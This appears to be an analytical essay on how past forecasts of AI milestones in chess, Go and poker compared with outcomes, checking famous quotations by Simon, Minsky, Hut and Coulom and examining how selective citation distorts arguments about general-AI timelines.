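# What errors in forecasting game-playing milestones imply for forecasting general AI

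## The forecasts, the outcomes and the arguments built on them

In the 1950s computer scientists began predicting when a machine would beat the best human players at chess, and similar predictions about Go, poker and other games followed. Machines have since beaten top players at chess, Go and poker, so those predictions can be compared with what happened. Forecasts of general AI (roughly, AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work people do) cannot be checked this way yet because it has not been achieved. People debating when it will arrive therefore often use the game forecasts to judge how much to trust AI forecasters.

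People draw opposite lessons from forecasts about games, because chess offers evidence that experts expect AI too soon and Go offers evidence that they expect it too late. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, as Muehlhauser (2016) records in a review of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. It took forty years, so this was an *early error*, meaning that the forecast date came before the event. The best-known mistakes about Go are *late errors*. Specialists were still naming dates in the 2020s and 2030s when a program beat one of the world's strongest players in 2016.

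### Milestones, general AI and hidden cards

A game milestone specifies a game and a level of machine play, and the level matters as much as the game. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. One question was when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life. The limit on training games makes this milestone much harder than the one AlphaGo had reached, though the game and the opponents are the same.

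"General AI" is more loosely defined than a win at chess, where the result is clear from the score. Grace and colleagues tried to capture the common notion with "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An earlier survey had asked only for a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar that should be met sooner. Wording alone can change the answers a lot. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a logically similar question, about the automation of every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 77 years later.

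Games also differ in what the players can see. In a *perfect-information* game such as chess or Go, players make every decision knowing everything that has happened so far. In a *hidden-information* game such as poker, players hold cards that their opponents cannot see. A game can involve chance and still have perfect information. *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* classes backgammon with chess because backgammon uses dice but hides nothing from the players.

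The difference changes what a program has to compute. A chess program can search forward from the position on the board through moves and replies. A poker program cannot tell which position it is in, so it has to choose one policy for all the positions that fit what it can see. Its opponent also studies its bets for clues. If the program bet only on strong hands, its bets would reveal them, so good play includes bluffing in the right proportion.

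The size of a game is a poor guide to its difficulty. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible states, fewer than checkers. Yet Bowling and colleagues count 17 years between the first game a program won against the world checkers champion and the first meaningful match a program won against poker professionals.

### The deciding matches

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, over six games in 1997, with two wins, three draws and one loss. It had lost to him the year before.

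DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought, developed AlphaGo. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional Go player, according to Google Research's *AlphaGo*. In the match that people remember, in March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol 4–1, as Inverse's *Poker or Magic* reported. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Using 2017 instead of 2016 changes every Go error by one year, which hardly matters when most of the errors are eight years or more.

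Poker has no single deciding match, because programs beat professionals at one variant after another. The University of Alberta's program Polaris narrowly lost to two professionals at two-player limit hold'em in 2007 and won a six-match contest a year later, according to Card Player's *Poker Computer Can Compete as “Low-Level Professional”*. Programs took longer to win at no-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount they hold. In 2015 four professionals finished about $733,000 in chips ahead of Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, which called the result a statistical tie. In January 2017 the university's Libratus decisively beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of the two-player no-limit game, as the university announced in *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Claudico and Libratus both played one opponent at a time. Pluribus beat professionals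 at a table of six in 2019, a date that the poker site PokerSkill also gives.

### What the forecasters expected

The record of chess forecasts is mixed, although chess is the standard example of experts expecting too much. David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet £500 in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and won. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he recalls later predicting that a program would first beat a reigning world champion in 1997, which was correct. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess and co-inventor of Unix, expected progress to be slower than it was. He later recalled being the pessimist in a room of optimists around 1980 and giving 2011 as the date.

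Levy did far worse at Go. He spent years telling "anyone who would listen" that a program would reach world-champion level in about 2035. Others also overestimated how long Go would take. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more, and conceded in a 2016 New York Times essay that he had been "way off". Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the team behind the champion checkers program, wrote in 2001 that Go would take many decades. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed another ten years.

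One specialist got the timing for Go about right. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, argued in 2007 that a program could reach world-champion level within ten years. His reasoning was mostly wrong, because he expected the program to use brute-force search, and AlphaGo relied heavily on neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself.

There is little evidence that experts predicted machines would succeed at poker later than they did. Showing this would require a specialist's dated forecast that machines would not beat top professionals until well after 2017. The evidence usually offered is a 1997 remark by the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who wrote that researchers were nowhere close to solving "huge games such as full-scale poker" and would probably never manage it. But *solving* a game means computing a strategy that no opponent can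 beat in the long run, and a machine can beat top players without one, as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov at chess. Papp (1998), in *The Gala System*, places the remark in this context, explaining that Koller and Pfeffer's software computed optimal strategies and could handle only vastly simplified forms of poker.

Even as a forecast about solving, it was only partly wrong. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, with a strategy so close to perfect that a human lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish it from perfect play. But that is the smallest variant people play competitively, and it is debatable whether it counts as "full-scale poker".

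Other remarks from the period are vague or roughly correct. When Polaris lost in 2007, Techdirt's *Humans Hold Their Own At Poker, For Now* (2007) said computers were still "a long time" from the top level, but gave no year. That same week, a wire report in The Washington Times (2007) said machines were expected to win within a decade, without saying who expected it. Libratus won nine and a half years later. Phil Laak, one of the two professionals who played Polaris, was a little too early in thinking the Alberta team would finish solving the limit game in the next few years, a view reported in Card Player's *Man Versus Machine* (2007). The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 gave a median estimate of 3.6 years, or about the start of 2020, for a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker. This is close to the date of Pluribus's win, but the comparison is loose because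 Pluribus never entered the World Series.

So there is very little evidence that experts predicted the poker milestone too late. The argument that they habitually predict game milestones too late has to rely mostly on Go.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Game | Predicted date | Actual date | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | Chess | By 1967 | 1997 | Early |
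| About 1980 | Ken Thompson | Chess | 2011 | 1997 | Late |
| Mid-1980s | David Levy | Chess | 1997 | 1997 | None |
| From 1994 | David Levy | Go | About 2035 | 2016 | Late |
| 1997 | Piet Hut | Go | About 2097 or later | 2016 | Late |
| 2001 | Jonathan Schaeffer | Go | "Many decades" | 2016 | Late |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | Go | By 2017 | 2016 | None |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Go | About 2024 | 2016 | Late |
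| 1997 | Koller and Pfeffer | Poker (solving it) | Probably never | 2015, limit only | Late, for limit |
| 2007 | Phil Laak | Poker (solving limit) | "Next few years" | 2015 | Early |
| 2007 | Unnamed, in a wire report | Poker | By 2017 | 2017 | None |
| 2016 | Researchers in a survey | Poker | About 2020 | 2019 | Close |

These are mostly forecasts that somebody found worth repeating, so counting the rows would say little about forecasters in general.

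### Three arguments from the record

The chess argument is the older one:

1. Leading AI researchers expected a machine chess champion decades too soon.
2. People who now forecast general AI are prone to the same over-optimism.
3. Therefore, readers should discount short timelines and move the dates later.

Muehlhauser examined a broader version of this view, that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped and that today's projections are therefore probably too optimistic. His impression from the histories is that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed general AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had made them cautious. If he is right, Simon's mistake is evidence about only one generation of forecasters.

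Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, according to which early researchers believed that getting to the essence of great chess would mean getting to the core of human intellect. For them, forecasting chess was almost the same as forecasting general AI. That makes the chess error more relevant to what they thought about general AI, and less relevant to forecasters who no longer hold the belief.

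The Go argument runs the other way:

1. Shortly before AlphaGo's victories, many specialists expected to wait about another decade.
2. They were wrong because a new method and a strong team arrived that they had not allowed for, and the same could happen with general AI.
3. Therefore, people should expect surprises, including general AI well ahead of the experts' dates.

The premise about specialists spread quickly. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported in 2016 that many had predicted it would take at least ten more years, and quoted the Go programmer David Fotland calling the leap "completely unexpected". The Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from AI, made much the same point during the Lee Sedol match. Ten years later, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo reached its milestone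 "a decade before many experts thought possible". The same essay presents general AI as now on the horizon. Levy's explanation of his own mistake, that he had failed to allow for Hassabis deciding to work on Go, fits the second premise.

"Expect surprises" can mean two things, however, and people confuse them. It can mean that forecasts should have wider margins of error on both sides, which the Go record supports fairly directly. It can also mean that the central date should move earlier. That requires a reason to think the next milestone will also arrive sooner than forecast, and chess milestones often arrived later.

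People who distrust both lessons tend to make the closed-world argument:

1. Games have fixed rules, a clear score and cheap, unlimited practice.
2. Most of the work that general AI would have to do has none of these.
3. Therefore, neither the chess errors nor the Go errors bear on when general AI will arrive.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made part of the case in the essay that Deccan Herald reprinted. She pointed out that AlphaGo recognised only patterns on Go boards, could not generalise even to a similar game with different rules, and needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few. DeepMind's later system AlphaZero partly addresses these objections. Hassabis describes it as able to teach itself any two-player perfect-information game from the rules alone. That meets the objection about different rules, but AlphaZero is still limited to a closed world, since those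 games all have fixed rules and a winner.

But even if Mitchell is right, the conclusion doesn't follow yet. Her point is about whether a program's skill carries over from games to other work, while the chess and Go arguments depend on whether forecasters' habits carry over. A person who is too hopeful about chess may be too hopeful about everything, including open-ended work. To rule out both arguments, a defender of the closed-world view has to show that moving from games to open-ended work changes both how hard the task is for machines and how forecasters go wrong.

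## Checking what the famous predictions said

The chess and Go arguments both rely on a few quotations, which people often copy from secondary sources. Copying can drop a condition or the speaker's name, and in one case it introduced the wrong deadline. Five checks catch most of these errors.

1. Find the first printed source. It settles the date of the forecast, and therefore the deadline.
2. Read the sentence in context, to see which milestone the speaker had in mind.
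3. Write down every condition and hedge that the speaker attached.
4. Note who reported the words. A forecaster's own article is better evidence than a journalist's account of a conversation.
5. Find out whether the speaker later disowned the words. An excuse that the speaker added afterwards is not part of the forecast.

The aim is to state each prediction as a claim that events could have proved wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) warns against cheating at this stage, since it is easy to exaggerate a forecast one dislikes or to weaken one's own until little could refute it. The paper recommends first finding the most reasonable testable version of a prediction, and only then asking whether it was true.

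Each quotation gets one of three grades. It is *sound* if the usual version is accurate and omits nothing that would change what it can prove. It is *sound but trimmed* if the speaker said it but the usual version omits something important. It is *disputed* if there is good reason to doubt that the speaker said it.

### Simon on chess, 1957

Herbert Simon made his chess prediction on 14 November 1957, in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had worked out the content with Allen Newell, and the journal *Operations Research* printed the talk as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The journal is a more reliable source for the occasion than the memoir by Hans Berliner on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page. Berliner, a strong chess player who later studied under Simon and Newell, remembered the talk as taking place in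 1956 and thought it was Simon's inaugural address as the society's president.

Simon predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". He attached one condition: "unless the rules bar it from competition". Three other predictions in the talk had the same time limit:

- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
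- Psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Short versions of the chess prediction tend to omit its condition about the rules. In principle, that condition could rescue Simon's prediction, because a machine barred by the rules could never hold the title. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) pointed out, a few months after Deep Blue's match against Kasparov, that even this match was not for a championship recognised by a major chess organisation. A US National Security Agency report from about 1964, quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2011), dismissed the idea of a machine champion as silly, on the grounds that bicycles would also win Olympic footraces if they were allowed to enter.

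The prediction failed because no machine was good enough in 1967, not because of the rules. Newell and Simon's own program lost to a ten-year-old ("a pretty bright one", Simon insisted in Stewart's *OMNI Interview* (1994)). Berliner laughed when he heard the prediction, because he had already read the articles about that program and saw nothing in it close to master-level play. The quotation is sound, since the condition helps to define the milestone as playing strength rather than possession of a title but doesn't change the result.

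Simon warned the audience that examples of successful programs of this kind were "still very few", and he credited the existing chess programs with only "the rudiments" of the game. He still gave a time frame of ten years, without qualification. Someone who reads the whole talk will probably think worse of the forecast than someone who has seen only the prediction itself.

Simon never disowned his 1957 prediction about chess. In 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist writing about the Turing test, emailed him to ask for the printed source. Simon supplied the reference and advised reading the entire article. He called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). Berliner remembered Simon defending such predictions differently, as good for science because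 they motivate a field to pursue important goals. If that was his purpose in 1957, the ten-year deadline may not have been his best guess. But he also defended the predictions as accurate, so it seems fair to score them as forecasts.

His excuse for chess came later. He told Stewart that he had been off "by a factor of four" because he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, and it never came. That may be a good explanation, but the printed prediction has no condition about effort. Simon based it on the speed at which research was already moving. (In the same answer he said that the job would take 40 years, not ten. The interview appeared in 1994, three years before Deep Blue won, so this was a new forecast, and it was right.)

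Another excuse, that the machines of the time were too slow, is harder to trace. In Michael Vox's forum post *Article* (2003), Simon appears to say this to *Astrobiology Magazine*, but he had died in 2001 and the magazine had assembled an imaginary dinner conversation from his earlier statements. The remark therefore has no date or context.

Simon told Stewart that all three companion predictions had come true within the ten years, apart from a possible quibble over the word "most" in the one about psychology. This assessment is generous, as the music prediction shows. His evidence was that he had played recordings of computer compositions to several professional musicians, who found them "aesthetically interesting", but the printed prediction required *critics* to find *considerable* aesthetic value. Simon had reported in the 1957 talk that a competent judge found music from the same university's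 computer aesthetically interesting, so by the standard he used in 1994, the prediction was already close to true when he made it.

Simon's 1994 account also weakened the theorem prediction, saying that a computer would prove a significant theorem but leaving out the words "discover" and "new". The closest match Sullivan could think of was a 1996 proof by a program at Argonne National Laboratory, which settled a problem about Robbins algebras that had puzzled mathematicians for over 60 years. The program proved the statement but did not discover it, and the proof came 29 years after the deadline.

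Simon's own letters are evidence against his prediction about psychology. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, argue that psychologists widely accepted the idea that the mind is a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon found their explanation of the delay convincing. He also recalled that he had tried to win over younger colleagues in his own department from about 1961, but that most of them "did not become believers".

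Careless copying can make the psychology prediction look much safer than it was. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020), a blog post with long extracts from the talk, ends the prediction at "qualitative statements" and omits "about the characteristics of computer programs". Without those words the prediction could hardly fail, because plenty of psychological theories are qualitative statements.

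Including the other three predictions from the speech strengthens the chess argument as it applies to Simon, because chess was not one unlucky guess among several good ones. But the four predictions share the same optimism, so they are much weaker evidence than predictions from four people would be. Simon and Newell also didn't speak for everyone. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied in the same journal with a *Letter to the Editor* whose "Principle of Optimism" advised would-be prophets never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell's own *Letter to the Editor* (1958), written in answer, summed up his view of their claims as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

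Simon also came close to forecasting general AI in the talk. He said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast.

### Simon on "any work that a man can do", 1960

Three years later Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This seems to supply the missing date, but the deadline depends on which printing one counts from. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* page, part of a website that lists failed AI predictions, dates the sentence to 1965 and gives the deadline as 1985. Muehlhauser traced it to a 1960 text, which makes the deadline 1980.

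He also printed the sentences around it, which are about the jobs people would have in 1980. Simon's answer relied on *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still pays the secretary to type, because her own time is worth more in court. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest lead. He listed work in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some face-to-face services, and some problem solving that follows no set procedure. He also expected people to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

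Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear Simon was talking about anything like general AI. This is only half convincing, because comparative advantage still applies when machines, like the lawyer, are better at everything, so Simon didn't retract his technical claim by invoking it. He separated the two points himself, saying that machines would "technologically" be capable of any work, while people would "economically" keep some of it. The technical claim is as bold as it looks, and by 1980 it was plainly wrong.

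The economic half matters when comparing Simon with modern forecasters. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that are both better and cheaper than human workers at every task. Simon expected that employers in 1980 would still have good reason to hire people for some tasks, so the world he described would not meet that definition. The quotation is accurate but shortened. It shows that a leading researcher expected very capable machines far too soon, but not that he expected them to replace human workers by 1980. His date and the survey's dates are forecasts of different things and shouldn't be compared directly.

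### Minsky in *Life* magazine, 1970

The most extreme of the famous quotations is also the one least certain to be authentic. On 20 November 1970 *Life* published an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot built at Stanford. It quotes Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, as saying that "from three to eight years" later there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". He reportedly added that the machine would then teach itself, reach genius level within months and soon have incalculable powers.

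Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser collected the evidence, which includes two histories of AI. Pamela McCorduck says in hers that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and Daniel Crevier says in his that Minsky vehemently denied the statement as soon as he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

A speaker has an obvious motive to deny an embarrassing forecast, so the denial alone would not settle much. The rest of the article is what makes it credible:

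- Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout, as "Shaky", and called Alan Turing "Ronald".
- He wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth. Crevier's history records that it could barely manage a straight corridor.
- Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, told McCorduck that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office. In fact the team was changing computer systems during the visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

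Minsky's own account is also poorly documented. He recalled that in those days he shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who said that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981, and the earliest of McCarthy saying something similar is from 1977. Muehlhauser also had no copy of the long rebuttal. Since no document from the time shows what Minsky thought in 1970, "disputed" is a more accurate grade than "false".

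Even researchers who study forecasts have relied on the article. Armstrong and colleagues cite it on their first page as an example of someone claiming that AI was imminent.

Those who believe the quotation should also include what comes after it. Darrach reported that many other researchers found Minsky's timetable somewhat wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. Fifteen years was still far too short, but Minsky's three to eight years was an outlier even in the article that made it famous.

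A safe replacement is Minsky's 1967 statement, written under his own name, that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he expected this by the mid-1990s. The chess argument still works with this quotation, because Minsky was still too optimistic, but it can no longer include the claim that a leading researcher expected a machine of human intelligence by 1978 at the latest.

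### How much of the early hype survives

Muehlhauser concludes that the early hype was real but that people commonly exaggerate it. His evidence that it was real doesn't depend on the *Life* article. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This guess also had a condition that is easy to omit when repeating it. It applied only if such a brain was built within a century, which Good thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines might take over the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years.

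Other prominent people were much more careful. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider described a period in which people and computers would think in partnership, before machines could do much of the thinking alone. He suggested this period might last 15 years, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

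These quotations are good evidence that several founders of the field expected general AI decades too soon, but not that experts as a whole did.

### The "hundred years" remark about Go, 1997

The best-known late error about Go appeared in a New York Times article two months after Deep Blue's victory: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and then "maybe even longer". Wei's *Notch one more for computers* reproduces a passage from The New Yorker that quotes the remark from the newspaper's article without naming a speaker. A reader could easily take it for the considered view of the science press or of the experts the reporter consulted.

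In the 2016 essay that Deccan Herald reprinted, the same reporter identified the speaker as Piet Hut, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Hut knew Go, but his field was astrophysics rather than Go programming. Armstrong and colleagues write that physicists, however distinguished, will generally be no more accurate about AI than anyone else.

Hut went on to say that a reasonably intelligent person who learned Go could beat every existing program within a few months. That shows how weak he thought the programs of 1997 were, but not how fast they were improving, and a forecast needs both. He also said "may be" rather than "will be", so he was describing a wait he found plausible without saying how likely it was.

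People quote the remark accurately but leave out who said it. Hut has acknowledged making it, so nobody disputes the words. It is still good evidence that an informed outsider could be badly wrong about Go, but showing that AI researchers were wrong would require quoting AI researchers. The reporter did call Hut's view "the prevailing wisdom", which suggests that he was not alone, but that is a journalist's impression of opinion 19 years earlier.

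### Coulom's "maybe ten years", 2014

Rémi Coulom is a much better source. In 2013, his program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, after starting with four extra stones. Coulom's forecast comes from Alan Levinovitz's report in Wired on 12 May 2014. According to American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014), Levinovitz was covering that year's computer Go tournament in Japan, whose two finalists each won a match against a human master.

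Levinovitz asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like to make predictions. People who repeat the ten-year estimate usually leave out that caveat.

Coulom's hedge doesn't make his guess any more accurate. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui without a handicap 17 months after the article appeared, and Lee Sedol 22 months after. But Coulom gave a number because a reporter asked for one, and he made it clear that he put little trust in it. He did not say that such a win could not happen sooner, which is the belief Hassabis's phrase about what experts "thought possible" describes.

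The quotation from Coulom is accurate but leaves out part of his answer. His full answer supports the modest version of the Go argument, that specialists' forecasts should have wide margins of error, and makes him a poor example of a confident expert whom events refuted.

Coulom's estimate was not unusual. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, who refereed the match between AlphaGo and Fan Hui, told Scientific American that Go players had expected computers to reach professional level eventually, but that "the feeling was it was going to take another 10 years or so". Manning described that feeling after he had seen the program win, when the contrast made a better story, whereas Coulom had made his prediction beforehand.

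## Correcting for selective quotation

*Selective citation* means quoting only the past forecasts whose errors support one's conclusion. Even if every quotation is accurate, the selection can make unbiased forecasters look biased.

### How selection creates a bias

Suppose twenty experts each forecast the year in which a program will win a certain game. Ten name dates that are too early, by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 13, 17 and 24 years. The other ten name dates that are too late by the same amounts. The experts miss by 8.5 years on average, so they are not very accurate, but their early and late errors cancel out, so the group has no average bias in either direction.

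A writer who thinks experts are too optimistic quotes the three forecasts with the earliest dates, which were 13, 17 and 24 years too early. Readers who take these as typical will infer that experts predict AI 18 years too early on average. Another writer quotes the three with the latest dates, and readers infer that experts predict AI too late.

| Forecasts the reader sees | Average error the reader infers |
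|---|---|
| All twenty | None |
| The three earliest | 18 years too early |
| The three latest | 18 years too late |
| The ten earliest | 8.5 years too early |

Quoting more forecasts doesn't help much if they all come from the same side. Even a writer who quotes half the list can mislead readers by 8.5 years. The two writers who each quote three forecasts also make the experts look about twice as inaccurate as they were.

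*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, cites an estimate that around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI existed by 2018. With that many to choose from, a writer can find three that support almost any conclusion, so quoting three shows only that at least three people held those views.

### Which forecasts reach print and stay in memory

Bold forecasts are more likely to reach print, so a writer can unintentionally end up with a lopsided set of quotations. COMPUTE! magazine's *Deep Thought* (February 1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) expected a computer to be world chess champion within four years. The Usenet discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993) reported a later median forecast, about 2000, from 43 experts and strong players at the 1989 world computer chess championship.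 Deep Blue won in 1997, so Adams's forecast was about three years too early and the median about three years too late.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect published forecasts of human-level AI to skew early. People who expect it within a decade have more cause to worry, so they write about it more, and publishers prefer alarming books. Someone writing about the year 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, and may leave it out if they don't. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and found that the statements gave somewhat earlier median dates. Its very rough estimate of the difference was less than a decade.

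Doubters often publish no date. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records that a panel of experts at the ACM's 1984 conference could not agree whether a computer would *ever* beat the best human chess player. The doubters were wrong, but without a date nobody can calculate by how many years, so they tend to drop out of the record. Muehlhauser suspects that doubters are similarly missing from the record of early AI research. Most publications in the field gave no timetable for general AI, and the scientists who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it than Simon and Minsky did.

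The errors that people can find also depend on when they look. A forecast of general AI by 1985 had clearly failed by 1986, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2090 is too late until general AI exists. For now, any list of failed forecasts of general AI will therefore contain only dates that were too early, however the remaining forecasts turn out. With Go, the forecasts for the 2020s and 2030s all failed at once when AlphaGo won, while the press was covering Go heavily and had less interest in forecasts that were about right.

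Selective quotation can distort even one person's record. David Levy remembers forecasting 1997 for chess, but Phelps and Whitley's discussion also mentions two other forecasts, from a book he wrote with Monty Newborn. In 1986 he extended a graph of programs' ratings and arrived at 1994, and in the 1989 poll he answered 2014. Depending on which forecast a writer quotes, Levy was three years early, correct or 17 years late.

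### Selective citation in the current debate

Both sides of the argument about general AI still quote the record in this way. The web page *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* starts with Simon's chess forecast, leaves out its condition about the rules, and lists only forecasts whose dates were too early. The list can't serve its stated purpose of helping readers "calibrate" their expectations of current forecasts, because someone could compile the same list whether experts had been too early nine times in ten or one time in ten.

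In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that, apart from a brief boom in the 1980s, the main theme of AI's history up to the early 2000s was "disappointment", and that test problems such as chess were "eventually mastered". Haigh is writing a history of the field rather than scoring its forecasters, but a reader could wrongly conclude that chess took longer than everybody expected. In January 1988 a reporter asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way" (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). Late that year the program Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, according to a February 1989 newspaper report, *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*.

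Other sceptics make the same argument without games. Silva, in *We Have Been Here Before*, compares Simon's "any work" forecast with today's claims. Yarrow Bouchard's *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025) uses recent examples, including Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would take over all radiology jobs by 2021. All of Bouchard's examples are forecasts that put an event too early.

The best-known use of Go as evidence that experts underestimate AI progress is a March 2026 statement by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that AlphaGo came a decade before many experts thought it possible. He named no experts and cited no survey, and "many experts" could be a small minority.

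Miles Brundage had objected to this account ten years earlier, on the eve of the Lee Sedol match. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) wrote that he knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on computer Go, and that claims of a long wait arguably rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". As a counterexample, he reported that the poker researcher Michael Bowling had told him in 2015 that a superhuman Go program would take at most five years to build. Another researcher had described a gathering of game-AI experts who generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another group could speed up progress. Brundage also pointed to an extrapolation of the trend in playing strength that had come within a year of the right date.

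Brundage chose his examples too, and some of them are informal recollections. He accepted that AlphaGo surprised some experts, including Coulom. His evidence shows that opinion was divided, but not how many people were on each side.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews makes a broader case for taking short timelines seriously, without using evidence from games. He says he was wrong in 2015 to dismiss a small community that expected AI to become enormously important. He now trusts its members much more, and praises two of them for accurate forecasts about 2025. But he picked out this community after its main prediction had come true. A fair test would also include other small groups that made equally strange predictions in 2015 and were wrong. Matthews does mention one group with a bad record, the Extropians, an earlier circle of futurists.

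A comment under Benjamin Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) claims that AI experts have been "generally too pessimistic". It cites a 2023 survey in which experts expected that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python programs until 2025, though it probably already could. One of the survey's many questions isn't enough to show whether experts are generally too pessimistic.

### The Turing centenary poll

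In June 2012 the ACM held a two-day meeting in San Francisco for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. Ken Thompson was there for a panel on computer system design (official programme, ACM 2012). The discussion turned to when computers would beat the best human players at Go, and Thompson answered first.

He replied that at the world computer chess championship, around 1980, he had predicted 2011 for chess, while all the other participants had been extremely optimistic. He was also very pessimistic about Go.

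The moderator then asked the audience to vote by a show of hands, starting at around 90 years and going down in ten-year steps. Some people voted for the long waits, more for 50 years, and a reasonable number for ten. When he asked who thought it would take less than ten years, one man raised his hand and the audience laughed. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui a little over three years later, and Lee Sedol five months after that.

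The man's reasons were not especially good. He mentioned progress in analysing facial expressions, which has little to do with Go, and the moderator told him he had spoken "like a true poker player". With so many people in the room, it isn't surprising that one of them was right.

The vote looks like an over-correction because Thompson had just told the audience a story that gave them reason to distrust short forecasts. But the story is poor evidence against short forecasts, since Thompson's own date for chess was 14 years too late. Any optimist who named a year after 1983 came closer than he did, and he didn't say which years the optimists had named.

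Thompson's memory of his own forecast has some support from the time. A Usenet post from November 1981, *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), reports that "Thompson thinks 25-30" years, which means 2006 to 2011. It also says he thought the brute-force method may have "hit a brick wall". Thompson was in a good position to judge, since his chess machine Belle had won the world computer championship in 1980 (ChessBase, *Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie win Japan Nobel Prize*). But mclure's own guess was 25 to 40 years, so by then Thompson was not the only pessimist in computer chess.

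There are good reasons not to treat the 2012 vote as a measurement of expert opinion:

- The question was ambiguous. A hand raised at "90 years" could mean *about* 90 years or *within* 90 years, and the second answer was correct. Somebody who expected a win within the decade could also have voted at "ten years", then lowered their hand at "less than ten" because it seemed to mean something much sooner.
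- Many people apparently never raised a hand. They may have thought that computers would never win, or they may have had no opinion they wanted to share in public.
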